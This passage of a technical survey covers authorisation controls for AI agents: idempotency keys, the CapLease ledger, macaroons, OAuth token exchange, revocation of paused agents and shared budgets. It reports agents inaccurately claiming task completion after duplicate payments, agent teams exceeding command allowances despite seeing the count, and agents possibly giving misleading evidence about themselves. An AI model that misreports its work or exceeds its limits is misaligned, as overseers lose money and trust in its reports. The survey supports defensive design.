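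Some services accept no key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action has taken effect before trying again. This works if the first request has already succeeded or failed, but it may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that repeated checks cannot solve this problem without a limit on the delay. Suppose one order never reaches the shop and another reaches it late. Until the late order arrives, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that eventually resends the missing order will also resend the late one if the delay is long enough, and the shop will then have two orders.

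Li used LIMBO, a set of simulated services with deliberately introduced faults, to measure the effect of waiting before looking up a timed-out request. When the request always took effect after 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before the lookup completed the task exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

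These figures strengthen the case for look-ups when an agent has been paused for a weekend. The pause has already lasted longer than almost any request takes to arrive, so the agent doesn't need to wait any longer before checking. A minute after a timeout, the key is the better protection, but by Monday the key may have expired and a look-up is likely to give the right answer. A's software could therefore look up the order first whenever the pause has lasted longer than the service's published window for keys, and ask a person if the service offers no look-up.

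The model shouldn't be responsible for keeping the key. When Li let every simulated service accept keys, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. After a delayed request, none of the 432 retries that used the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second, for instance by adding "-retry1". Keys can also change in ordinary workflow code. A key created outside a saved step changes when the workflow replays, so AWS tells developers to create it inside one. CapLease avoids both problems by calculating the key from the ledger's record.

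### How often agents ask again

To find out how common repeat requests are, Xu and colleagues tested three families of language model on 282 high-risk actions. They ran each action three times per family with each of four kinds of uncertainty at the end, which gave 10,152 trajectories (complete runs of an agent). The agents made an equivalent second request in 4,036 of them, or 39.8%.

| What the agent experienced | Equivalent second request |
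|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rate ranged from 36.0% to 44.0% across the three model families, which the main text does not name. An issuer that tracked only token numbers would have issued a new token for each of the 4,036 requests.

The 39.8% figure counts requests made after the researchers had deliberately created uncertainty, so it is not the rate at which agents pay twice. Li got a very different result in a setting where agents could often check what had happened. Across six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 0.5% of episodes with a timeout and a lost acknowledgement ended in a duplicate, compared with 18% for two weaker models. Li's instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates became more common, mainly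 among the weaker models.

Better models still caused duplicates when an immediate look-up gave no useful answer. The frontier models did so in 56% of episodes when the timed-out request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the second case the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to investigate, so only a key attached to the first request can prevent the duplicate. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager who reads A's report on Monday would probably not find the second payment there.

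In Li's tests, a common type of client library that automatically resends failed requests cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated the action before any error reached the model. If the company's software uses such a library to resend orders, the library has to reuse the key too.

### Comparing CapLease with a server ledger

Xu and colleagues then ran CapLease and several alternatives through 282 workflows, each containing four kinds of failure. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard are systems that decide whether an agent may take an action. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the user signs a grant for one exact operation and a separate custodian carries it out, so the agent never holds the password or key. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that got through.

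| Control | Unauthorised first action | Changed details | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
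| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second and third rows show why a company needs both checks. Counting uses doesn't stop an action that nobody should have approved, and an approval that passes the authority check can still be used twice.

The 100% for SUDP seems harsh. In the protocol that Yu and colleagues describe, every new grant needs a fresh signature from the user's authenticator, such as a security key or phone. The test let SUDP create a second grant under the first confirmation, which could happen if software signs on the user's behalf, as the protocol permits. If a person has to sign, a second grant requires a second approval, and CapLease would also open a new record for that approval. SUDP can count uses too, but it keeps a separate count for each signed grant.

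The last row, Server Ledger, is the most informative. It uses the same records and transitions as CapLease, but it gives the agent only an authenticated pointer to the record and keeps everything else on the server. CapLease gives the agent a manifest, which is a signed document listing the action, the confirmation, the budget and the conditions. Both designs blocked every failure in the table and passed every test of concurrent use, theft, crashes, delegation and revocation, including 28,200 races between a revocation and a preparation.

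This equality isn't surprising, since the two designs share nearly all their parts. But it is a good control, because it shows that the elaborate token adds no protection against repeated use. Even with a validly signed manifest, A has to check the ledger to see whether a slot is still free. The manifest can help when separate systems need to read an approval's terms. A company that already has a reliable database could add a table of approvals and keep its token format. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026), an experimental draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, also starts from the point that a signed token alone can't enforce a shared budget or survive retries safely.

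Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the software on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No used approval became available again, and no action happened twice as long as the receiving service respected the key. When they removed that protection, an action that had taken effect just before a crash could happen again. None of the 7,896 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 or 10 uses went over budget. All 1,128 legitimate combinations could use their full allowance, which shows that CapLease was not safe merely because it refused everything.

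The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. A ledger in another data centre would add network delays, but they would still be short compared with the time a language model takes to plan an order.

Refusals were a bigger practical problem. On 100 tasks that included an attack, agents that received a plain refusal completed 9 safely. A structured explanation raised this to 37, and help with replanning based on the reason raised it to 55. A's software should therefore return the reason for a refusal, such as "already ordered on Friday" or "approval withdrawn", so that A doesn't look for another route.

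### Recognising the same request

The count works only if the ledger can match different descriptions of the same action. "$500" and "500.00 USD" should give the same σ, as should a saved contact's name and the account number behind it, but payments to two different people called Bob should give different values. CapLease matches descriptions using rules written for each tool and rejects a call that remains ambiguous.

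Xu and colleagues tested these rules on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. Without the tool-specific rules, 13.9% of the equivalent pairs (about 45) were not recognised as equivalent. With the rules, this fell to 0.9% (about three). They found no case in which the rules treated two different actions as the same, although a test of this size can't rule out an error rate of around 1%.

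An unrecognised repeat shouldn't lead straight to a second payment, because the ledger also checks that the confirmation belongs to that exact action. The manager is more likely to get another approval request, worded differently from the first, and may well say yes. If A splits a $500 order into two of $250, an idempotency key alone would not catch it, but neither half matches the approved action, so each should need its own confirmation.

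A company writing such rules could use the method in *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which is to replay an action the user has approved, changing one detail at a time, and check whether the agent still treats it as approved. The purchasing company could change the supplier, then the amount, then the delivery address. Each change should require a new approval, but a different spelling of the same address should not.

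### Tools with the wrong label

The ledger does not record actions that bypass it. CapLease is meant for actions with outside effects, such as payments and messages, so it depends on a correct description of each tool. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases (97.1%) ended in an unsafe action. With correct descriptions, none did. Treating outside content as if it came from the user led to unsafe actions in 94.1% of cases, while omitting the company's policy affected only 1.5%.

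A signature on the description protects only against tampering. In a test of 27 high-risk tools, the system rejected every attempt to downgrade a signed description and accepted every attempt to downgrade an unsigned one. If the developer makes a mistake in the description and then signs it, the signature is still valid.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard with optional tool labels such as "read-only" and "idempotent". These labels are hints, and client software must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, a tool without a label is treated as able to make changes and unsafe to repeat. This default matters because labels are often missing; *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. A missing label may cause an unnecessary approval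 request, which is much less serious than a wrong label that lets a payment bypass approval.

Nobody seems to know how many labels are wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the labels of 98,291 tools but did not call any of them. Only 12.9% had a meaningful label about whether their changes were destructive. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description and code can stop matching through ordinary neglect, so a correct label may become wrong after an update. For purchasing agents, the company would do better to write its own short list of tools that can spend money and check the list whenever one of those tools changes.

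### When a revocation arrives after Prepare

The ledger processes revocation and preparation in sequence. If the manager revokes the approval while the slot is Issued, A can't prepare the slot. If A has already prepared it, revocation comes too late, and recovery continues with the existing key.

In ordinary operation, this exposes the company for perhaps a few seconds, but a pause can extend it to days. Suppose A prepares the $80 order on Friday and crashes while sending it. On Saturday the manager withdraws the approval. On Monday A's software finds a Prepared slot and sends the order again. What happens then depends on Friday's outcome and on whether the receiving service still has the key:

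| What happened on Friday | Service still has the key | Service has deleted the key |
|---|---|---|
| The service made the payment | It returns Friday's result | It pays a second time |
| The order never arrived | It makes the first payment, against the manager's wishes | It makes the first payment, against the manager's wishes |

The case for letting recovery continue is that the ledger doesn't show what happened on Friday. If A stops, the company may have paid for a chair without any record of it. But A finds out by sending the order again, and if the first order never arrived, the second one causes the payment.

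*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a different option, in which a company can choose to have the withdrawal of an approval invalidate authorisations already issued. The withdrawal raises a version number for the approval and related conditions but leaves the epoch of the agent's general authority unchanged, so the agent can continue with other work. Checking such a number before every retry would stop A's order on Monday, but it would not show whether Friday's payment went through.

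The company's own payment service could handle both questions by checking them in the right order. It first looks for the key in its permanent records. If the key belongs to a completed payment, the service returns the result even though the approval is gone, because returning it spends no money. If the key is unknown, the request would be a new payment, so the service checks the current approval and epoch before making it. If it checked the epoch first, it would refuse A's request for a payment that had already gone through, and A might then report that the company owed nothing. The service may also be unsure whether a payment reached the bank, but it keeps running over the weekend, so it can usually find out before the bank's own window for keys closes.

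Xu and colleagues are less clear about a policy change that comes after Prepare. Their design rejects calls with the wrong epoch, but recovery continues with the existing key. A company adopting the design should decide explicitly whether a lower cap stops a prepared order that may never have been sent.

### Uses and money

The budget b is a number of uses, but it also limits spending within a single approval because σ includes the price. An approval for five $80 chairs allows at most $400 of spending. CapLease doesn't limit total spending across approvals, so ten agents that each hold an approval for one $200 order can spend $2,000 without exceeding any of their budgets.

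Agent A's order shows the difference. Suppose the manager approved the $600 order on Friday with b = 1, and A went to sleep before preparing it. If the manager lowers the cap on Saturday and this raises the policy epoch, the check at Prepare will catch the change. But if the cap stays at $1,000 and the only change is B's $400 purchase, the approval is still in date, its epoch is current and its one use is still available. CapLease would admit the order and take total spending to $1,300. Even if the authority gate checked the balance before issuing the approval on Friday, that check would not have included B's later purchase.

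To prevent this, the step that moves the slot to Prepared would also have to reserve $600 in the shared ledger, and fail if only $300 is left. The reservation would then have to be updated whenever the slot's state changes. If A crashes after Prepare, the company can't safely release the $600 until it knows whether the payment went through. An $80 chair with an unknown outcome would therefore tie up $80, and a $600 order would tie up most of the agents' budget.

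## Passing narrowed permission to other agents: Macaroons and OAuth token exchange

An agent often passes part of its work to another agent. Suppose agent A, which may order any office equipment, asks a specialist ordering agent, C, to buy chairs. If A gives C a copy of its own token, C can do everything A can. A should instead pass on a narrower permission, and the service that receives C's order should be able to verify that it is narrower.

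*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, compares two ways to pass on narrowed permission. A can write the narrower token itself without contacting anyone, or ask a server to issue one. The first is faster, but the company may then not know that C exists when it needs to stop C.

### Adding restrictions to a macaroon

A macaroon is a token whose permissions its holder can narrow but not widen. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) builds these tokens from message authentication codes. Each code is a short value calculated from a message and a secret key, using a standard method such as HMAC, and nobody can produce the right value without the key.

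The company's payment service keeps a secret root key, K. It gives A a token containing a random identifier, n, and this code:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

To make a token for C, A adds three restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. Each step uses the previous code as its key:

1. s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier is Northfield")
2. s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order is $300 or less")
3. s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time is before Tuesday 18:00")

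C receives n, the three restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. When C places an order, the payment service repeats the whole calculation from K and compares the result with s₃. It then checks the order against each restriction.

If C deletes the time limit, the service's calculation ends at s₂. C would have to present s₂, which it doesn't have and can't work out from s₃. If C changes $300 to $900, the service arrives at a different code. C can add the restriction "order is $900 or less", but an order has to satisfy every restriction, so the $300 limit still applies. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for OAuth tokens built as macaroons, where the earliest expiry time applies. C can also narrow its token further and pass it to another agent.

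In Birgisson and colleagues' measurements, adding a restriction to a macaroon took about 55 microseconds in Python, while generating one key pair for a public-key alternative took 54 milliseconds. The main disadvantage of macaroons is that only a service with K can verify the token. The company can't share K with its suppliers, because anyone who has K can create a token with no restrictions. Biscuit, a later format that also lets holders add restrictions offline, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify a token.

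### Asking a server for a narrower token

OAuth token exchange, standardised as RFC 8693, puts a server in the middle. A sends the server its own token as the "subject token", which shows whose authority is involved, and C's token as the "actor token", which shows who will act. It also states what C needs to do. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with fields such as these:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
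|---|---|---|
| sub (subject) | The manager | The person whose authority C is using |
| act (actor) | C, with A recorded inside as the earlier actor | The agent that is acting, and the one that delegated to it |
| scope | Order chairs from Northfield | What C may do |
| exp (expiry) | Tuesday 18:00 | When the token ends |

The separate fields let the payment service distinguish C's orders from the manager's. South contrasts this with impersonation, where an agent uses a person's login and the service can't tell the agent from the person.

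A must send the server a request for each delegation, so it can't delegate while the server is unreachable. But the server can then apply the company's current policy and keep a record of C.

The server also has to decide whether C's permission is narrower than A's. It can do this if it defined both scopes, but scopes are just labels, and different organisations choose different ones. If A's token has the scope "purchasing-basic" and C's has "orders.write", a supplier can't tell which allows more. *AI Identity* (2026) says services can't automatically reject a step that widens permission because they lack a shared vocabulary. A proposed standard, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires services to validate the whole delegation chain and never let an agent pass on more permission than it holds. A service can enforce that rule only if it can compare the scopes. Macaroons avoid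 the comparison, since adding a restriction can never widen a token, but the service must still understand what each restriction means.

### Withdrawing A's grant while C is paused

Suppose A creates C's token on Friday and C pauses before using it. On Saturday the manager withdraws A's grant. On Monday C resumes with a token that has more than a day left. What happens depends more on how the payment service checks the token than on which kind of token it is:

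| Arrangement | Extra requests | C's order on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroon, checked only against its restrictions | None | Accepted |
| Macaroon, with a look-up of identifier n | One look-up per order | Refused |
| Macaroon that requires a recent proof from the grant service | One request for each new proof | Refused, because C can't get a new proof |
| Exchanged token, checked only by signature and expiry | One per delegation | Accepted |
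| Exchanged token, checked with the server | One per delegation and one per order | Refused, if the server linked C's token to A's grant |

The last row has a condition because RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event and leaves it to each deployment whether revoking the original token also ends the new one. A server that records C's token with no link to A's grant may still report that token as valid on Monday.

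The look-up in the second row can be simple. Birgisson and colleagues note that a service can keep its root keys in a database and revoke a macaroon by deleting the macaroon's key. Every token derived from A's begins with the same identifier and needs the same root key, so one deletion stops A, C and any agents C has delegated to, even if the service has no list of them. To stop only C, the service needs something specific to C, such as a number that A added as a restriction and the service can block.

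The proof in the third row uses what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. The payment service could add a restriction to A's original macaroon requiring a statement, no more than a minute old, that the grant is still active. C can't remove this restriction, so on Monday it has to ask the company's grant service for a statement, and the grant service refuses. An agent that was running on Saturday could use its last statement for up to a minute after the withdrawal.

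South's white paper describes revocation in such systems as "critical, and largely unsolved", and finds no clear way to pass it down a chain of tokens that agents have narrowed offline. This conclusion may seem too pessimistic given the options above. Deleting a key works well for the purchasing company, which runs the only service that accepts its macaroons.

The problem is much harder when many organisations accept the same token. With Biscuit, a supplier, a delivery firm and a bank might each verify C's token using the issuer's public key. A could delegate to C without telling anyone, and C could delegate further without telling A, so the issuer has no complete list of the agents to notify. It could publish the identifier of A's original token as revoked, but C could still act at any service that didn't receive the notice and check tokens against it.

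### Why a short expiry may not be enough

Giving C's token a shorter expiry than A's limits how long C can continue on its own, even when nobody revokes the token. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed its plan. If A needs C for only an hour, C's token should last about an hour, even if A's lasts all week.

But if C needs more time, someone has to renew its token, and with macaroons A can do that. Suppose C's token expires on Friday evening and A's is valid until Wednesday. On Monday C asks A for another token. A doesn't know about the withdrawal, so it adds a new time limit to its own macaroon and sends C the result. C can continue like this until Wednesday, even though each of its tokens expires on time.

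As with automatic OAuth refreshes, renewal should check the root grant (the manager's original grant) as well as the parent agent's token. Token exchange makes this easier because A has to go back to the server, as long as the server looks up the grant before issuing anything.

### When C has permission from two agents

Suppose the manager has authorised both A and B, and each has separately asked C to order chairs. If the manager withdraws only A's delegation to C, C should still be able to work for B. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path leads to it from a root, the trusted starting point of the permissions.

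They represent the delegations as a graph, G, with an arrow, e, for each one. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that a path from a root can reach. Withdrawing e should remove exactly these agents:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". To apply the formula, software finds every reachable agent, removes the withdrawn arrow and searches again. Any agent found only in the first search loses its authority. Removing the arrow from A to C leaves the path through B, so C and the delivery agent keep their authority.

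Two common shortcuts fail here. Stopping C and every agent below it also stops B's work. Following only the delegations that one organisation manages can miss a delivery agent in another organisation whose only authority came through A.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods in LangGraph on 25 combinations of workflow and input, running each 20 times. Thirteen of the 25 had an agent with more than one parent. In 320 selected withdrawals where an agent had another valid parent, their rule always kept the agent active, while the method that stops everyone below the withdrawn delegation always stopped it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, that method stopped the right set of agents only 35.7% of the time, and the single-organisation method 49.0% of the time.

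The rule's perfect score is partly true by definition, since Liu and colleagues used the rule to decide which answers were correct. The results are more useful as a measure of how badly the shortcuts can do. Liu and colleagues also chose the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how often the shortcuts fail in ordinary use.

The formula also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. Suppose the manager withdraws A's and B's delegations to C at the same moment. If software checks each withdrawal separately, it keeps C active both times because it treats the other delegation as still valid. Combining the two results leaves C active with no valid path. In tests on random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals.

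VERA determines who should lose authority but doesn't notify services of withdrawals, so a service that hasn't received Saturday's withdrawal will calculate the wrong answer on Monday. The rule also assumes that either parent can authorise C independently. If the company requires both A and B to agree, the formula doesn't apply, because losing either should stop C.

C's remaining permission may not cover the job it was doing either. Suppose A allowed orders of up to $300 and B allows up to $200. If A withdraws its grant, C stays active under B's, but it shouldn't resume a $250 order for A. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes recording which grant supports each piece of work. If that grant is withdrawn, the work must stop or move explicitly to another grant that is sufficient on its own.

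The same paper adds a fence at each receiving service, which refuses new actions under the withdrawn grant's old epoch. In a small local test, an already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the grant at its source. It failed in two runs that also installed the fence, and in two more that involved a restart and an outdated process. If the company can't confirm that every fence is in place, the protocol reports the result as unknown, however long it has waited. That is sensible with paused agents, because C may resume after a long silence.

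### Leases for agents that change

C may also have changed by Monday. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers agents that gain new tools, memories or models after receiving permission. Its authority lease lists a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, the permitted types of effect, and a budget, τ, for the number of protected actions.

A lease is fresh if it meets two conditions:

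- Nobody has revoked or suspended it.
- The agent has carried out fewer than τ protected actions under it.

Neither condition depends on time, so a pause alone never ends an unused lease, as with other use limits. Zhang and Zhang leave out a deadline so that one number can represent the budget, but they note that a real system could include a deadline as well.

They also define an order for leases under the same grant. One lease is no greater than another if its goal and phase are the same or more specific, its resources and effects are subsets of the other's, and its budget is no larger. To combine two leases, software keeps only what they have in common and takes the smaller budget. A child's lease must stay within the combination of its parent's lease and the needs of its task:

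| Part of the lease | A's lease | C's task | Most that C can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Equip the office | Buy chairs | Buy chairs |
| Phase | Ordering | Ordering | Ordering |
| Resources | Northfield and Eastgate | Northfield | Northfield |
| Effects | Order, cancel | Order, pay deposit | Order |
| Budget | 5 actions | 8 actions | 5 actions |

C doesn't get permission to pay a deposit, because A didn't have it. Nor does it get permission to cancel, because the task doesn't need it.

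A separate list, the transition envelope, specifies which changes the grant can survive. If the company replaces C's language model over the weekend and the list doesn't include a change of model, an external monitor suspends the grant before C's next protected action, even if that action is an order within C's limits. A token alone can't provide this protection, because replacing the model doesn't alter the token.

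The system can increase an agent's active permission within the grant's limits when it has suitable evidence, such as successful tests, but never above a ceiling that the user set at the start. A fixed ceiling seems wise because an agent may be able to produce misleading evidence about itself. The paper presents a formal model and does not measure how well a monitor could detect the relevant changes. It also leaves open how to pass a revocation on to an agent's later generations.

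### Two buyers and one chair

The smaller-budget rule looks as if it should stop agents from buying too much. A simple test shows that it doesn't. Suppose the company needs one chair, and A has a lease with τ = 1:

1. A creates a lease for C with a budget of one order. The smaller of one and one is one, so the lease is valid.
2. A creates the same lease for another buyer, D. This is valid too, for the same reason.
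3. C orders a chair. The monitor counts the order under C's lease, which is now used up.
4. D's lease has no orders counted under it, so it is still fresh. D orders a second chair.

A hasn't used its own lease either, so by the same test it could order a third. Each action counts under exactly one lease, and the rule doesn't deduct a child's budget from its parent's. The grant can restrict which child leases A may create, but a rule that only compares each child with its parent doesn't add up the children's budgets.

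The total grows quickly if the children delegate as well. If every agent can pass its full budget, τ, to m others, and this continues for d levels, the agents together can carry out this many actions:

τ × (1 + m + m² + … + mᵈ)

With one order, two children per agent and two levels, the total is seven.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and Zhang's main theorem, which states that every effect the agents produce falls within some ceiling that the user issued. The theorem concerns only the kinds of effect, not how many occur, and all seven orders are of a permitted kind.

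South recommends limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, so that the harm is predictable if revocation is late. But C and D would each have their own allowance, as with Parakhin's use limits.

To keep the total at one, A would have to give up whatever it passes on:

A's remaining budget + C's budget + D's budget ≤ A's original budget

CapLease's child contexts follow this principle. Even if A intends to follow it too, A can't enforce it reliably from its own saved state. Suppose A gives its one order to C, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint saved before it did so. The restored state shows the order as unused, so A gives it to D. C and D now both hold valid tokens, and neither token shows that the other exists. The record of the division must therefore be kept outside A's checkpoint.

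Macaroons have the same limitation. A restriction is a test that the payment service applies to one request, r. If a token has restrictions P₁ to Pₖ, the service accepts r only when all of them hold:

P₁(r) and P₂(r) and … and Pₖ(r)

A budget applies to all the requests together. For orders r₁ to rₘ, it requires:

amount(r₁) + amount(r₂) + … + amount(rₘ) ≤ budget

C and D can each satisfy "order is $300 or less" and spend $600 between them. To enforce the total, the service needs to know what it has already accepted:

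| What the payment service needs to know | Can a delegation token establish it? | What else the service needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and unaltered? | Yes | The right key |
| Is C's permission no wider than A's was? | Yes for a macaroon; for an exchanged token, if the server enforced it | An agreed meaning for each restriction or scope |
| Has the token expired? | Yes | A correct clock |
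| Has the manager withdrawn the grant? | No | The current record or a recent proof |
| Has another agent already bought the chair? | No | A count shared by all the buyers |
| Is there enough money left? | No | The ledger |

Every macaroon that A derives keeps the identifier n, so the payment service can use one counter for n to count orders from A, C and D together. If C orders the chair, the counter reaches one and the service refuses D's order. The service must check and raise the counter in one indivisible step. If C and D use different payment services, separate counters would again allow two chairs, so the services have to share a record or divide the allowance between them in advance.

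## How agents overspend a shared budget: the Token Budgets study

Two agents can exceed a shared budget even if each one checks the limit before it spends. Heng (2026) states as a proposition in *Global Coherence* that whenever two or more agents share a budget, two of them can make purchases that are each valid from the same starting point but together exceed the budget. For example, if the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents may each spend 6, for a total of 12.

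The proof closely follows the example. Each agent's check uses only the budget and that agent's own spending. It approves a purchase of 6 because that purchase would be valid if the other agent bought nothing. Since the other agent's spending doesn't affect the check, both checks still pass when both agents buy. Repeating the checks or using a more capable model doesn't help, because neither check includes the total. Heng's two remedies are to check one authoritative total at the moment the spending takes effect, or to divide the budget in advance.

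Heng also tested a team of agents, made up of a planner, an executor and a verifier, on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for groups of agents. The three shared an allowance of 20 command runs. They exceeded it in all five trials, using about three times the allowance. When they could see the live count, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five trials. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall.

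Five trials of one task is a small sample. The proposition also doesn't fully explain why teams that could see the count overspent, since a current count shows when the allowance is used up. Some of these agents may have continued past the limit anyway. Refusing the 21st command prevents overspending in either case.

### Collecting reports of overspending

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) looked for cases in which agents had cost their users money. Most of that money was spent on language model usage. The tokens in the title are the fragments of text that providers bill for, not tokens that grant permission.

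Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub that each had at least 1,000 stars and either a budget setting or an issue about runaway costs. Khan then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidate issues, and kept 110 that reported a loss, described how the failure happened or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

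Of the 110 entries, 63 were confirmed overruns. The rest were 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget controls and 5 borderline cases. In the most expensive incident, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while compacting a conversation. Maintainers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they fixed the bug before it had cost someone money.

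Khan sorted all 110 entries by their main cause:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 |
| The software doesn't show or count costs properly | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Storage multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no overall budget | 12 |
| Several agents spend from one budget at once | 11 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the provider | 6 |
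| Images and other media multiply the cost | 6 |

The order is only a rough guide. A second person sorted the same entries independently, and agreement between the two was moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The counts also include the feature requests and acknowledged gaps, so they don't show the causes of the 63 incidents alone.

Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. But this doesn't fully confirm the figure of 63, because Khan decided separately which entries counted as confirmed incidents, and the two bug labels together cover 82 entries.

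### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

The catalogue shows that the same kinds of overspending happen in many separately developed projects, but not how often. Khan selected projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the search was bound to find complaints. Issue trackers also don't record how many runs stayed within budget. Many users never report a problem, and companies with private software report problems internally.

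As a partial check, Khan took another 20 popular agent projects without first looking for cost problems, and found qualifying reports in 12 of them. This makes it less likely that the original selection produced the whole pattern. But only one person classified these reports, in many cases relying on an issue's title and first comment. The 60% figure is also a share of projects rather than runs, so a project with one complaint after a million successful runs counts the same as a project in which every run overspends.

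The catalogue has 25 entries from 2024 and 52 from 2025. Khan doesn't treat the increase as evidence that the problem is getting worse, because many more people were using agents by 2025.

### Three child agents and one small budget

Khan's main experiment on shared budgets reproduces the cause with 11 entries, where a parent agent starts several children that spend from one budget. In each trial, three children tried to call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The budget was usually 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units, but its price wasn't known until it finished, so the software used an estimate of 31 units.

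The version without a lock overspent like this:

1. Child 1 checks that its estimate of 31 fits within the budget of 60. It sends its call and waits for the reply.
2. Children 2 and 3 make the same check while child 1 waits. The record still shows nothing spent, so both send their calls.
3. The replies arrive, and each child records 23 units. The total is 69.

Another version put a lock around the check so that only one child could run it at a time, and reserved the money before making the call. Child 1 reserved 31 units, which left 29, and the software refused the other two children. When the reply arrived, child 1 returned the 8 units it hadn't used.

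Khan ran 30 trials in each of five conditions:

| Version | Budget | Trials over budget | Average spent | Calls allowed per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
| Python, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Rust, budget divided among the children | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget divided among the children | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 |
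| Rust, shared budget, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

The two Python versions can be compared fairly because they had the same budget and made the same kind of call. The lack of overspending in Rust, a programming language with stricter rules about memory, is less informative. When Khan divided 60 units among three children, each had 20, less than the estimated 31 needed for a call, so none made a call that could overspend the budget. With 100 units, three calls used only 69, so even the unlocked Python version would have stayed within budget.

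The shared Rust version used a much shorter prompt that cost 1 unit per call, so three calls could not exceed 60 either. This condition does show that the lock worked, since it let one child through and refused two, as in Python. Khan acknowledges the difference in prompts and leaves a test with matched prompts for later.

None of these conditions tested a divided budget that had room for some calls but not all. A separate trial on Rig, a Rust toolkit for agents, is closer to ordinary use. Four agents shared a pool of $0.05, made 23 calls and spent $0.04. One agent made 11 of the calls and another made two, because budget was allocated first come, first served. This was a single deployment with a shared pool, so it doesn't test divided budgets either.

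The 30 trials per condition also provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would, because Khan used a setting that makes the model's replies nearly identical each time. The result of 30 out of 30 demonstrates how the race works, but it isn't the rate a company should expect. When Khan varied the budget, the unlocked version overspent whenever three calls cost more than the budget, and never otherwise. A company could therefore run such a program for months without overspending, then do so for the first time after lowering the budget.

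The locked version avoided the overrun but left money unused. After child 1's refund, 37 units remained, enough for another reservation of 31, but the refused children didn't try again. A practical system would put them in a queue or tell them when to retry.

### A budget value that a program can use only once

Khan's Rust software represents a budget as a value of an affine type, meaning that a program can use that value at most once. Rust's compiler enforces this rule when it checks the source code and turns it into a runnable program. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and produces a new one for what remains. Splitting a budget of 100 into 60 and 40 uses up the original 100, so the parent can't also spend it.

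Khan wrote three Rust versions of the mistake in the unlocked program. One gave the same budget to two children, another copied the budget, and the last used the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three, so a developer would find the mistake before the program could spend anything. Within one program, the compiler therefore makes a parent give up whatever it passes to a child, a rule missing from Zhang and Zhang's leases.

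Linear types, which are stricter, require a program to use a value exactly once. Khan chose affine types because discarding an unused budget leaves money unspent but can't break the cap.

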